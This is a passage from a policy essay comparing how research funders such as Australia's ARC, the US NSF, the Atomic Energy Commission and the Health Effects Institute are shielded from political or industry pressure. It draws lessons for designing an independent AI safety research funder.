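When the minister uses this power, they must give the intelligence committee a written statement of each decision as soon as practicable and table a statement in both houses within 15 sitting days. The tabled statement need contain only the date, the section of the Act and a description of the research programme. Sheil's panel had wanted the minister to state reasons, but the Act dropped that requirement. The council must give a university written reasons and 28 days to respond before ending a grant over an alleged breach of the grant agreement, but a university whose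 project the minister blocks on security grounds gets neither. The Group of Eight, which represents the largest research universities, had asked for at least a confidential briefing for someone with security clearance.

### Who should answer for the money

The Liberal-led opposition voted against the bill. Its education spokesperson, Sarah Henderson, told the Senate that the government was "removing itself from any accountability" for a very large amount of taxpayers' money, InnovationAus reported. The opposition warned that a board could go "on a frolic" and approve grants irresponsibly, and said elected politicians had the common sense to judge proposals.

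The opposition's argument had some merit, since voters can remove a minister but not a board. Some of the 32 projects sounded odd enough that Liberal senators made fun of them in the debate, and a taxpayer might reasonably want somebody to defend such spending in public. But the veto had not provided that accountability. An accountable minister would announce a refusal and explain it, whereas senators had to get most of the details from officials, in one case more than a year later. The Act makes ministers answer for the rules of each competition, which they are better placed to judge than a proposal in medieval history.

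The Greens supported the bill but thought the remaining veto was too wide. Their education spokesperson, Mehreen Faruqi, objected to the words "international relations", because supporting research with foreign partners is also one of the council's purposes under the Act. Prior and Brennan reached a similar view from the drafting. The minister must consider any foreign government funding and any link with a foreign university, and many ordinary applications involve one or the other. The minister may also consider "any other matters".

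The Australian Government (2024) replied that the phrase "security, defence or international relations" matched other legislation, such as the law controlling defence exports. It also noted that it had accepted an amendment from independent senator David Pocock tightening the definition of designated programmes. The match with other legislation explains the wording but does not show that it is narrow enough. A phrase that suits the export of weapons parts may be too loose for deciding whether a historian can work with a university in Beijing.

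### The Abdel-Fattah case

The first big dispute after the Act took effect was over a fellowship, and it involved neither of the minister's remaining powers. Randa Abdel-Fattah, a sociologist at Macquarie University in Sydney and a well-known pro-Palestinian campaigner, had a four-year grant worth A$870,000 to study Arab and Muslim Australian activism since the 1970s. In April 2024 the press reported that she had led a protest involving children at the University of Sydney, and Henderson called on Clare to cancel the grant. That November the council asked Macquarie whether the protest was connected with the research. Macquarie replied that she had attended in a private capacity.

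In January 2025 Abdel-Fattah told a symposium that she looked for ways to "bend rules", and that she had decided against holding an academic conference that her grant was partly meant to fund. *The Australian*, a national newspaper, reported this on 30 January. The next day Clare wrote to the chair of the council's board, asking for an investigation of the grant "as a matter of priority". His spokesperson told Independent Australia that grant holders had to follow the rules and that the government had asked the board to make sure they did.

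Macquarie opened a review on 3 February, although McLennan told the council that the university had no evidence of misconduct (*Notification of review of FT220100427*, 2025). Two council officials visited on 5 February. According to the Australian Research Council's *Record of ARC Site Visit to Macquarie University* (2025), they said the council was considering suspending the project, and that the chair would receive advice the next day "to inform a response to the Minister". The council suspended the grant on 12 February.

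In its suspension notice, the Australian Research Council (2025) cited her remarks about the conference and a possible conflict of interest. It accepted that researchers should be free to express political views, but said there could be a significant risk of conflict when researchers campaign in the area they are publicly funded to study. A funder could raise the same concern about the many AI safety researchers who campaign for regulation of the systems they study.

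The accountants EY examined the spending, Macquarie assessed the research integrity questions, and a committee of the council then checked Macquarie's work. In November 2025 the committee found that Macquarie's process had been thorough and had addressed all the integrity concerns, according to the Australian Research Council's *Macquarie University Grant FT220100427* (2025). The council asked for A$368.30 back and was still querying A$5,335.95 of travel costs. Before deciding whether to restart the grant, it also wanted Macquarie to confirm or promise several changes, including a risk plan covering "any potential for adverse publicity for the project". The World Socialist Web Site (2025) reported that on 23 December Abdel-Fattah announced she had been cleared of all the allegations and the fellowship had been restored. Macquarie had barred her from working on it for ten months.

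Clare's supporters said the suspension was about probity, not politics (*Research grant suspension 'about probity, not politics'*, Times Higher Education, 2025), while hundreds of academics condemned his intervention. A funder has to ask questions when a grantee boasts about bending the rules, and the council had already asked some in November without a letter from the minister. It might well have suspended the grant anyway. But officials were preparing advice for a reply to Clare within a week of his letter, so he probably at least determined the timing. Sarah Henderson said in *Grant suspension a start but more needed to stamp out antisemitism* that he had acted only after sustained pressure from the opposition, Jewish organisations and *The Australian*.

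The case is weak evidence that the reform shifted pressure from vetoes to letters. Henderson made her first demand before the Act took effect, and a veto on new grants could not have affected a fellowship that already existed. The case does show a gap in the Act, which bars directions about whether to approve a grant but does not address requests to investigate one. A formal direction must be a published legal instrument and be listed in the council's annual report, but neither rule applies to a letter. Donelan's letter to UKRI worked in much the same way. The suspension relied on a clause in the grant agreement, so it could start at once, without the 28 days' notice that the Act now requires before the council ends a grant for a breach.

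### Thirteen refusals in 2026

Clare first used the security power in 2026. On 14 May he told parliament that he had refused 13 applications, according to the Australian Research Council's *Update on Research Security* (2026). Six were for Discovery Projects, the main scheme for fundamental research, and Times Higher Education reported in *Labor minister vetoes research grants on national security grounds* (2026) that the board had intended to fund them. Five were for collaborative Linkage Projects and two for equipment. Walker-Munro calculated in *The government has blocked funding to 13 research projects for security reasons* (2026) that this was more than double the number of security vetoes in any earlier year.

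Clare declined to explain the decisions. They may all have been sound, since a project could involve a foreign military laboratory without its reviewers knowing. Future Campus' *Clare Vetoes 13 ARC Grants* noted that the vetoes followed press coverage of earlier grants involving Iranian scientists, but that does not show the coverage influenced him. Parliament learned of the refusals from the minister, which is an improvement on Christmas Eve 2021. But it learned only roughly how many projects he had blocked and in which schemes, which is not enough for anyone outside government to tell whether he used the power properly.

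An AI safety funder would be far more exposed to this power than a general research council. Its grantees would often have foreign co-authors, some would take money from foreign governments' AI institutes, and they would routinely study cyberattacks and biological weapons. A minister could find a security or diplomatic reason to block almost any of their projects, including one that embarrassed a company from an allied country. If the minister does not have to give reasons, even confidentially to the researchers' university, a veto meant for rare emergencies could work almost like the general veto that Australia abolished.

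The security checks have also delayed grants that nobody wants to block. Senators heard in February 2026 that processing times for important schemes had grown by up to six months since the law changed, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant delays feared as ARC ramps up ‘due diligence’* (2026). Hundreds of Linkage Projects applicants were due to get their results in May, six months after a selection committee had made its choices, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant vetoes add to delays and confusion for Australian research* (2026). Clare had blamed such delays on ministers when the Act passed.

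The Act provides for an independent review of the board in the financial year that began in July 2026. The reviewers must consider whether the board's functions, size and membership are appropriate. The Act does not require them to look at the minister's security power.

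## The US National Science Foundation and presidential control

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main American public funder of basic research outside medicine, with a budget of about $9 billion a year. In the 1940s Congress and the president argued for five years over whether scientists or elected politicians should be accountable for research grants, a question that later divided the Australian parliament. Their compromise depended more on presidents' restraint than its text suggested, and it broke down in the 15 months after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025.

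### Truman's veto

Vannevar Bush, an engineer who had directed American military research during the Second World War, proposed the foundation in a 1945 report, *Science, the Endless Frontier*. He wanted the government to pay for basic research through a body whose members understood it. JSTOR Daily's *Science in War, Science in Peace* quotes his 1947 testimony that the foundation should be "fully responsible to the people", by which he meant Congress. He also accepted most of the executive branch's normal procedures, except a few he feared would hamper research funding. Historians have nonetheless often taken him to want science insulated from politics.

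In 1947, Congress passed a bill close to Bush's plan. With the Senate's consent, the president would have appointed 24 part-time members who had to meet only once a year. They would have chosen nine of themselves to form an executive committee, which would normally have appointed the director.

President Harry Truman refused to sign the bill. He wrote in his message (Truman Library, 1947) that it would leave the foundation "divorced from control by the people" and that it implied "a distinct lack of faith in democratic processes". He argued that the Constitution makes the president responsible for carrying out the laws, yet the bill would have put "two layers of part time boards" between him and the director.

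Truman also worried about what political scientists now call capture. Most of the foundation's members would have worked for universities and other organisations that could apply for grants, so people would have suspected favouritism even if the members were honest. He wanted eminent scientists to advise and full-time officials to decide. This conflict of interest would be worse in a field as small as AI safety.

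### The 1950 compromise

The *National Science Foundation Act of 1950* gave Truman control of the director, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent for six years "unless sooner removed by the President". It also gave the scientists the National Science Board. The president appointed its 24 members and the Senate confirmed them. They served six-year terms, a third of which ended every two years, so a president who served one four-year term could normally replace only two-thirds of the members.

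The Act gave the Board considerable power. The director could not make a grant until the Board had "reviewed and approved" it, and the president could not appoint a director until the Board had a chance to make recommendations. But the Act did not protect Board members from removal. American courts have generally treated a fixed term as a limit on how long someone may serve, which does not by itself stop a president from dismissing them sooner.

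Congress later weakened the Board through amendments listed in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code. In 1968 it replaced the Board's general authority over the foundation with a duty to set policy, and let the Board delegate its powers to the director. In 1976 it required the Board to work within national policies set by the president and Congress. According to NSF, the Board now approves the agency's annual budget submission and its major new programmes and awards, rather than every grant.

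In 2012 Congress also ended Senate confirmation for Board members, in a law that streamlined appointments to many posts. Widder (2026), a long-standing advocate for the agency, blames researchers as well as politicians for this. He writes in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* that the research community "nodded through a governance change it did not understand".

### Cancelling grants after the award

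Starting in early 2025, NSF cancelled grants it had already awarded, including many on diversity or misinformation, saying the projects no longer matched its priorities. Counts vary with the date and what they include. Harvey (2026), in *Trump eliminates NSF advisory board*, reported that NSF froze or cancelled more than 1,500 grants worth over $1 billion in total, while Zhang (2026), in *NSF Acting Director, Chief of Staff to Exit*, cites a count of more than 1,700 terminations. The director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, whom Trump had chosen in his first term, resigned in April 2025 as the terminations accelerated. NSF also lost about a third of its staff.

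Peer reviewers had already judged these projects. The Haldane principle and the Australian reforms are mostly about how a funder chooses grants, and protecting only that choice does little for a researcher whose money stops in the second year. An AI safety funder would need a separate rule limiting the grounds on which it or a minister could end a grant.

On 7 August 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, that also covered new grants. It required each agency head to name a senior political appointee to set up a review of whether funding competitions and awards fit the agency's priorities and the national interest. Appointees must use their "independent judgment" and may not "routinely defer" to anyone else's recommendations. Agencies may still use peer review, but only as advice. They must also write grant terms that let the government end an award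 that no longer serves the agency's priorities.

The order goes further than the Australian ministers' vetoes, because appointees can shape a grant competition before anyone applies, refuse proposals after peer review and end grants already awarded. The order would still arguably satisfy the Haldane principle as Britain's 2017 Act defines it.

The administration argues that grants are taxpayers' money, so people who answer to voters should decide what the money is for. Its order cited spending on diversity programmes and on research of little social use. The argument for accountability to voters is serious, and Truman made a version of it.

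As in Britain and Australia, the argument works better for themes than for individual grants. An appointee who rejects one proposal among thousands probably knows less about it than the reviewers did, and voters are unlikely to hear of it. Truman wanted officials he could hold responsible, but he also wrote that universities deserved decisions made on a "completely impartial and objective basis". An appointee with a duty to advance the president's priorities would struggle to make such decisions.

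### What the courts restored

Researchers and states sued over the terminations, with mixed results. In June 2025 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ordered NSF and two other agencies to restore grants to University of California researchers. She found that the agencies had probably broken administrative law by ending some grants with form letters that gave no specific reasons, and had probably violated the constitutional protection of free speech by ending others because of their connection with diversity. NSF then suspended about 300 grants, worth $108 million, at the university's Los Angeles campus, and in August she ordered it to restore those too.

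That month a judge in New York refused to give 16 states similar relief. Then the Supreme Court ruled 5–4, in a case about health research grants, that ordinary federal courts probably could not order the government to pay out terminated grants. Those claims belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which mostly awards money and does not usually reinstate grants. Compensation several years later would not help a research group that had already broken up. The courts restrained the administration, but whether a laboratory got its grant back depended on where it was, who sued and how early.

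### The end of the Board

On 24 April 2026, all 22 serving members of the National Science Board received e-mail notice that their positions were "terminated, effective immediately" (Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration*). Their staggered terms were supposed to prevent complete turnover, but staggering only slows a president who waits for vacancies instead of dismissing members.

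Several days later, the White House explained the dismissals by citing *United States v. Arthrex*, a 2021 case in which the Supreme Court limited the power of officials whom the Senate has not confirmed. It said it wanted to work with Congress to update the Board's statute. *Administration Explains National Science Board Firing as Criticism Grows* (Taylor, 2026) reports two replies. Julia Phillips, one of the dismissed members, said the Board knew about the ruling and had taken care to present its positions as recommendations to NSF. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, said a president with a real legal concern would have gone to Congress instead of dismissing everyone.

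Their objection is strong. *Arthrex* concerned patent judges, and the Court's remedy was to let the Senate-confirmed head of the patent office review their decisions. NSF also has a Senate-confirmed director, at least when the post is filled, so Congress or the courts could have applied the same remedy. The 2012 change supplied the legal argument for the dismissals, and Widder argues that it made them possible. But members had no removal protection, so Trump could probably have dismissed them even if the Senate had confirmed every one.

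Scientific American reported that 37 Nobel laureates were among the signatories of an open letter calling the dismissals "an alarming attack" on American research. The White House told NPR that NSF's work "continues uninterrupted", according to Michigan Public (2026). If that is true, it raises doubts about the Board's place in the design, because the law requires the Board's approval for budgets and major awards, and NSF should find it difficult to work without it. The Board's seats were still empty in September.

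### What *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves

Two months after the dismissals, the Supreme Court settled much of the argument about whether Congress could have protected such a board from dismissal. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. A statute allowed presidents to dismiss its five commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democrats without alleging any of these, and one, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. She relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 ruling that had upheld the commission's protection.

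The Supreme Court overruled that precedent by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, who needs subordinates to carry out the laws and can answer for them only if he can dismiss them. When one person is in charge, Roberts wrote, people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He concluded that the commission uses executive power because it writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies, so the president must be able to remove its commissioners at will.

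In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. She also asked why the Federal Reserve, the central bank, should escape the rule. The majority had treated it separately because of its distinct history, which a new AI body would lack. According to Ballotpedia, the Court voted 5–4 the same day in *Trump v. Cook* to keep Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook in post while her case continued.

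The ruling changed little at NSF, whose director the president could always dismiss. Its effect on a new American body would depend on what that body does, because the Court declined to define the limits of executive power. The Court did say that an agency exercises this power when it "executes" a law against private parties. So Congress almost certainly cannot protect the head of an AI regulator from dismissal by the president if the regulator could fine companies or force them to hand over models.

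A body that only investigates and reports has a better chance. The Court cited an earlier ruling that such work may merely help Congress to legislate, and said Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions. Congress might therefore be able to protect the head of an AI testing body that reported to it, though such a body would have no power to make companies cooperate. This matters for the US government's existing centre for testing advanced AI.

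A research funder is harder to classify. Giving money to willing applicants doesn't look much like enforcing a law against them, but deciding how to spend public money under a statute is ordinary work for the executive branch. A cautious designer would assume that the president could dismiss the funder's leaders. US law doesn't bind other countries, and Australia gave its research council's board removal protection in 2024.

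The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists tools Congress can still use, such as requiring Senate consent for more appointments, prescribing procedures, requiring supermajority votes, and setting quorums. These tools are much less useful against a president who is happy for an agency to do nothing than against one who wants it to act, and a research funder does most of its good by spending money. NSF's own quorum is also weak because it is half the confirmed members plus one, so it shrinks with the Board. A board of four could apparently act with three present.

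### Money and the Senate

Congress protected NSF most effectively through the budget. The administration proposed to cut the agency's budget by 57% for 2026, but in January 2026 Congress rejected the cut and provided $8.75 billion. Widder calculates that, adjusted for inflation, this is almost exactly what NSF received in 2006. The administration's 2027 request would cut the budget by 55% and abolish the directorate for social science, according to AERA's *President Trump Dismisses Members of the National Science Board* (2026). Widder reports that the share of proposals NSF funds would fall from 19% to 7%.

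An appropriation sets how much an agency may spend but does much less to determine who receives the money. Keivan Stassun, an astrophysicist dismissed from the Board, told Medill that the White House would very likely withhold funds that Congress had approved for NSF. The grant terminations had already shown that a secure budget does not protect every grant. A president can also give new work to a different agency. Trump's Genesis Mission, the government's main programme for using AI in science, is centred on the Department of Energy.

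The Senate's power over appointments has also had some effect. In early 2026 Trump nominated Jim O'Neill, a former deputy health secretary and investment manager, as director. He would be the first director who was neither a scientist nor an engineer, according to The California Tech's *All 22 National Science Board Members Removed* (2026). In *Trump’s Nominee to Run NSF is Unqualified*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, Reyes (2026) objected that confirming him would tighten the administration's control over an agency that Congress had meant to be independent.

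The Senate health committee scheduled a vote on O'Neill's nomination for 18 November without holding a hearing. Two Democratic senators protested in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Baldwin Call on Chair Cassidy to Hold Hearing* (2026). That morning the health committee's Republican chair, Bill Cassidy, cancelled the vote. He was concerned that O'Neill "did not do enough to stand up for science", according to SEJ's *Senate Panel Vote On National Science Foundation Nominee Is Abruptly Pulled* (2026). A senator from the president's own party had stopped the nomination, at least for now, which the Board could not do. The Board had at least five weeks to make recommendations between the nomination and the Board's dismissal. If Trump chooses somebody else while the seats are empty, he will have no Board to consult.

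The Senate can withhold consent and still get a director it doesn't like, because an acting director can start work without a Senate vote. Brian Stone, who has run NSF as acting director since Panchanathan left, plans to leave at the end of 2026. If the Senate has not confirmed anyone by 1 January, the agency's leaders will be "working closely with the White House" to find another acting director, according to a staff memo that Zhang quotes.

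## Safety research in nuclear power and car emissions

The British and Australian research councils and NSF fund work across most of science, and few companies lose money because of any one grant's findings. Two American bodies have funded research that, like AI safety research, can hurt an industry, and they handled the conflict of interest in opposite ways. The Atomic Energy Commission, a federal agency, both promoted reactors and ran research into reactor accidents. The Health Effects Institute (HEI), a non-profit corporation, takes money from both vehicle makers and their regulator but lets neither choose the studies.

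### One agency for promotion, licensing and research

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to put nuclear technology under civilian control. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and told the commission both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it. The commission helped pay for new reactor designs, licensed the plants that used them, and owned the laboratories that studied how those plants might fail.

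In 1961 the five commissioners moved the licensing staff out from under the general manager, who ran the promotional programmes, but left research under him. The licensing staff could ask for an experiment, but the Division of Reactor Development and Technology controlled the money. Milton Shaw, who had come from the navy's reactor programme, ran the division from the mid-1960s. He regarded water-cooled reactors, the type electricity companies were buying, as a mature technology whose remaining problems were mostly for the manufacturers to solve. He gave priority to the breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. A committee of outside experts, which Congress had set up to advise on reactor safety, repeatedly pressed for more research on accidents in water-cooled reactors.

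The most feared reactor accident begins with a broken pipe. Cooling water escapes, and because the fuel keeps producing heat even after the reactor shuts down, it can melt within minutes or hours. Early reactors were small enough that engineers trusted the containment building to hold a melted core. By the late 1960s companies were ordering much bigger reactors, and nobody could promise that containment would hold. Safety then depended on the emergency core cooling system, which floods the core with fresh water. Engineers had designed these systems largely by calculation. The Atomic Energy Commission had planned a realistic test since the early 1960s, using a small working reactor in Idaho, but the project ran years late.

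In the winter of 1970–71, researchers in Idaho tried a much cruder version, with an electrically heated core about nine inches high. Steam pressure kept about 90% of the emergency water from reaching the core, and that water ran out through the broken pipe. The rig differed from a real reactor in size and layout, so the result did not prove that real systems would fail. But it contradicted the calculations the commission was using to license plants.

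In June 1971 the commission issued interim rules requiring applicants to show by calculation that the metal tubes around the fuel would stay below 2,300°F (1,260°C). The Union of Concerned Scientists, led on this issue by the physicist Henry Kendall and the economist Daniel Ford, attacked the rules as unproven, and the commission agreed to public hearings. The hearings opened in January 1972, lasted more than 100 days and produced over 20,000 pages of transcript.

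The commission's own researchers gave the most damaging testimony under cross-examination. Several from Oak Ridge, its laboratory in Tennessee, testified that they doubted the calculations. A manager at the company running the Idaho work agreed that Shaw's division was probably inhibiting open discussion of nuclear safety to avoid public enquiries. Alvin Weinberg, Oak Ridge's director, had also raised concerns with the commission, and he lost his post at the end of 1973. He wrote in his memoirs that Chet Holifield, a powerful member of the congressional committee overseeing the commission, had told him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time to leave nuclear energy.

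The commission had suppressed awkward findings before. In the mid-1960s, scientists at Brookhaven, another of its laboratories, updated a 1957 estimate of the damage the worst reactor accident could do. Their figures were much higher because reactors had become larger. The commission did not publish the work, and the papers came out only in 1973. This happened without pressure from any minister or president, because the same managers were responsible for both the industry's success and the research that might slow it down.

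### What the split fixed

The commission began the reforms itself. In 1973 its new chair, Dixy Lee Ray, moved safety research from Shaw's control to a separate division, and Shaw resigned. At the end of that year the commission adopted final cooling rules that lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F and used more cautious assumptions.

Congress went further in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. Research and promotion went to a new energy agency, later part of the Department of Energy, and licensing went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Act also gave the regulator its own Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research and told other federal agencies to carry out studies it requested, at the regulator's expense. Congress expected the office to check the industry's safety claims and to leave reactor development to others. Without the office,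 the licensing staff would still have depended on experiments run by the promoters. British proposals to keep AISI separate from any future AI regulator involve a related choice, since a regulator without its own researchers has to rely on research done by others.

The long-delayed Idaho reactor ran its first nuclear test in December 1978, with the new regulator directing the programme. Emergency cooling worked better in these tests than the licensing calculations predicted. This supported the industry's claim that the systems would work, though critics had been right that nobody knew this beforehand. The delay also hurt the industry, because the cautious assumptions in those calculations limited how hard companies could run their reactors, and the regulator did not allow more realistic calculations until 1988.

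Separation did not guarantee good choices of research. Four months after that first test, a valve stuck open in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water, and the reactor partly melted. The regulator had concentrated its research on large pipe breaks, the subject of the hearings, and had done much less on small leaks and human error. An AI safety body could make the same mistake if it spent its budget on whichever danger had caused the last public controversy.

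The 1974 design also does not protect the regulator from the president. The Act lists the same three grounds for removing a commissioner as the law that covered Federal Trade Commission members in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Donald Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, in June 2025 without alleging any of those grounds. After *Slaughter*, the Act probably no longer protects commissioners from dismissal, because the commission licenses plants and fines their owners.

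### Two paymasters for one institute

In the 1970s, the government and the car industry each had their own scientists studying car pollution, and neither side believed the other's. In 1977 Congress required vehicle makers to test the health effects of their emissions. *Building Trusted Science To Inform Often Controversial Decisions*, a set of slides by the Health Effects Institute (HEI), describes the result as "dueling, defensive science" that did not improve anyone's understanding. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the companies' chief executives negotiated during 1978 and 1979, and launched HEI in 1980.

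The legal duty mattered because carmakers had to produce health research anyway, and any research that EPA dismissed as biased was a waste of money. The agency, in turn, had to defend its rules in court against companies that would attack its science. Both sides therefore wanted a referee out of self-interest, which is probably a more reliable motive than goodwill.

EPA and the car and engine makers normally contribute about equal amounts to HEI's core programme. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) reported that 24 companies were sharing the cost with EPA. The companies pay into a common budget rather than for particular studies. HEI also runs side programmes with other sponsors, including oil companies.

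New directors need the approval of both the industry and EPA, as the Health Effects Institute noted when two joined in 2020, so each side can block a candidate who seems too close to the other. The first chair, Archibald Cox, served until 2001. He was the Watergate prosecutor whom President Nixon had ordered his officials to dismiss in 1973, so few people could question his independence. The current chair, Richard Meserve, used to lead the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Requiring both approvals may favour cautious, eminent people over those with strong views, but the arrangement has two advantages over those at UKRI and NSF. A new government cannot appoint a friendly board by itself, and the president has no legal power to dismiss a private corporation's directors.

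### From proposal to published report

The sponsors have their say at the start. HEI consults them and others on a five-year research plan, much as ministers set broad themes for a research council. After that, the sponsors are meant to stay out. The award record for EPA's latest grant, on HigherGov, a website that compiles federal spending data, describes the steps:

1. HEI issues a call for proposals, about once a year, on a topic from the plan.
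2. Outside scientists assess the applications.
3. The Research Committee, made up of independent experts, reviews them again and selects the studies.
4. The board checks the whole selection process and gives final approval.
5. The Research Committee oversees the work until the team submits its report.
6. A separate Review Committee has the report assessed and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses.
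7. HEI publishes a report on every study, together with the commentary.

The two committees are independent of each other and of the sponsors, according to the Health Effects Institute's *About HEI*. People who chose a study and supervised it for four years want it to have been a good idea. The Review Committee has no such attachment, so it can write that the sample was too small or the conclusion too strong. NSF and the research councils put a lot of effort into judging proposals but usually leave academic journals to judge the results.

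The duty to publish every study addresses a less visible form of bias. If a sponsor could shelve unwelcome reports, an honest selection process would still produce a misleading literature, as Brookhaven's shelved accident estimate shows. Vehicle makers helped to pay for an HEI study, published in 2025, that produced evidence in favour of regulating them. It found that national limits on exhaust emissions had probably helped to prevent poor birth outcomes, while local measures to reduce traffic congestion seemed to do little.

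This procedure is expensive. In the year to June 2025, HEI's core research programme spent $4.8 million on the studies and $3.7 million on planning, supervising, reviewing, publishing and publicising them. Much of the $3.7 million, which is 43% of the total, pays for work that makes the studies credible, though a minister looking for savings would see it as overhead.

The separation is weaker outside the core programme. The Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists its outside reviewers, and none of those for the core programme works for a vehicle maker. But the reviewers for the energy programme, which studies oil and gas extraction, included one employee of ExxonMobil and one of the American Petroleum Institute, both of which fund HEI. Industry reviewers may well catch technical errors that academics miss, and they do not sit on the committees that make the decisions.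 Still, an AI safety funder that copied this arrangement would have to explain why a frontier AI company's staff were commenting on a study of its models.

### Reanalysing the Harvard and Cancer Society studies

HEI's best-known test came from two studies it had not funded. The Harvard Six Cities study, published in 1993, followed about 8,000 American adults for 14 to 16 years. The American Cancer Society study, published in 1995, followed more than 500,000 adults across the country for seven years. Both found that people died at higher rates in places with more fine particles, the tiny specks in smoke and exhaust that reach deep into the lungs. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for smoking, education and other differences.

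In 1997 the EPA used the studies to justify its first limits on fine particles, which could cost industry billions of dollars. Companies and members of Congress demanded the raw data. The researchers refused because they had promised the participants confidentiality. Outsiders could not tell whether the researchers were protecting privacy or hiding a bad study, so the dispute could have gone on for years.

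Harvard asked HEI to organise an independent reanalysis. EPA and the vehicle makers could both accept HEI because each paid half its core costs and had approved its directors. The original researchers could hand over their files without making them public. HEI appointed an expert panel to oversee the project and chose a team under Daniel Krewski, a statistician at the University of Ottawa, who had not worked on either study. A separate panel reviewed the team's report, as with any other HEI study.

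Krewski's team first compared samples of the original questionnaires and death certificates with the computer files, then tried to reproduce the published results. They found some programming errors, including one that had cut short the records of some participants in the Harvard study, but correcting them barely changed the results. The table gives the relative risk of death in the most polluted cities compared with the least polluted in each study. A relative risk of 1.26 means a death rate 26% higher.

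| Study | Difference in fine particles (micrograms per cubic metre) | Relative risk, original | Relative risk, reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Six Cities | 18.6 | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| American Cancer Society | 24.5 | 1.17 | 1.18 |

The team then tested the association by using different statistical models and adding factors that the original researchers had left out, such as local incomes, climate, access to health care and other pollutants. It held up in most of these tests, but it was strong among people with less education and absent, or nearly so, among those who had studied beyond high school. It also shrank considerably when the team added sulphur dioxide, a gas from burning coal and oil, so the association with fine particles might partly reflect the effects of a wider mixture of pollution. HEI published these findings with the rest in 2000.

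A reanalysis can catch errors and fragile statistics, but it cannot fix flaws in a study's design. Both studies estimated each person's exposure from the average air in their city, and Krewski's team had to do the same. The reanalysis's findings were also not binding. In 2018 EPA, under a new administration, proposed restricting its use of studies whose underlying data were not available for others to check, which could have excluded both studies. HEI formally responded in 2020, and a federal court threw out the final rule in 2021.

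### Public money since 2025

EPA grants gave HEI's core programme $25 million for 2015–2020 (EPA, *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute*, 2019) and another $25 million for April 2020 to March 2025 (EPA, *Health Effects Institute (2020-2025)*). The next grant started in September 2025, five months after the old one ended, and is worth $15 million over five years, 40% less before adjusting for inflation. It comes from EPA's Office of Air and Radiation, which writes the rules that HEI's research informs. The award record lists the grant under goals that include restoring "American energy dominance" and protecting car industry jobs.

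HEI's accounts, which the Health Effects Institute published in the annual report, show a more complicated picture than a simple cut.

| Source of income | Year to June 2024 ($m) | Year to June 2025 ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for the core air pollution programme | 4.30 | 2.22 |
| EPA contracts for energy research | 2.38 | 5.14 |
| Industry | 5.27 | 5.25 |
| Other | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| Total | 12.97 | 13.25 |

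EPA's total contribution rose by about 10%, but the money moved from a grant for the broad programme to contracts for research on oil and gas. This resembles the change at UKRI, where the total grew but the part that researchers direct did not. HEI also spent $2.5 million more than it received that year, and its net assets fell to $5.9 million, from $10.6 million two years earlier.

The cut could upset the balance that HEI's credibility depends on. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors* describes the funding as "typically" balanced between EPA and the vehicle industry. If the companies kept funding the core programme at the old rate while EPA paid $3 million a year, the industry would become the main sponsor, and people who distrust carmakers would be less likely to believe the next reanalysis. If the companies cut their share to match, the programme would lose about twice as much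 as the government had withdrawn. Matched funding therefore increases the effect of each sponsor's contributions and of its cuts.

### Industry money for AI safety

The nearest equivalent in AI is much smaller than HEI and has no government funding. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with money from those four companies and several philanthropists. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* puts the fund's total at more than $10 million, while HEI receives about $13 million every year.

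The Meridian Institute, a non-profit organisation, independently administered the fund when it made its first grants in April 2024, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, reported a second group of projects, chosen from over 100 proposals through "a rigorous review process". The remaining money is to go to narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks.

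The companies' own association now manages money for research that may embarrass them, so a researcher with such a proposal might reasonably not apply, even if all the grants went to the best proposals. If an administrator had closed, HEI's companies could not have taken over its committees without EPA's agreement. The AI fund's philanthropists could in principle provide a similar check, but they have no rules to defend in court and no power over the companies. Britain's Alignment Project pools public and company money for research, which is closer to HEI's mix of funding.

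The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes using industry money to audit companies' AI systems rather than to fund research. The federation, a Washington policy organisation, wants Congress to create a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors. Companies that opted in would pay fees to support the auditors, and the clearinghouse would assign auditors to companies.

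The proposal overstates the problem when it says that safety claims now depend "entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on outside evaluators the companies select. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test models, though they rely on the companies' consent. Companies still have a conflict of interest when they evaluate their own models or choose who does. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), an NPR report, describes Anthropic and OpenAI expanding their work with outside testers while people question both the science and the testers' independence.

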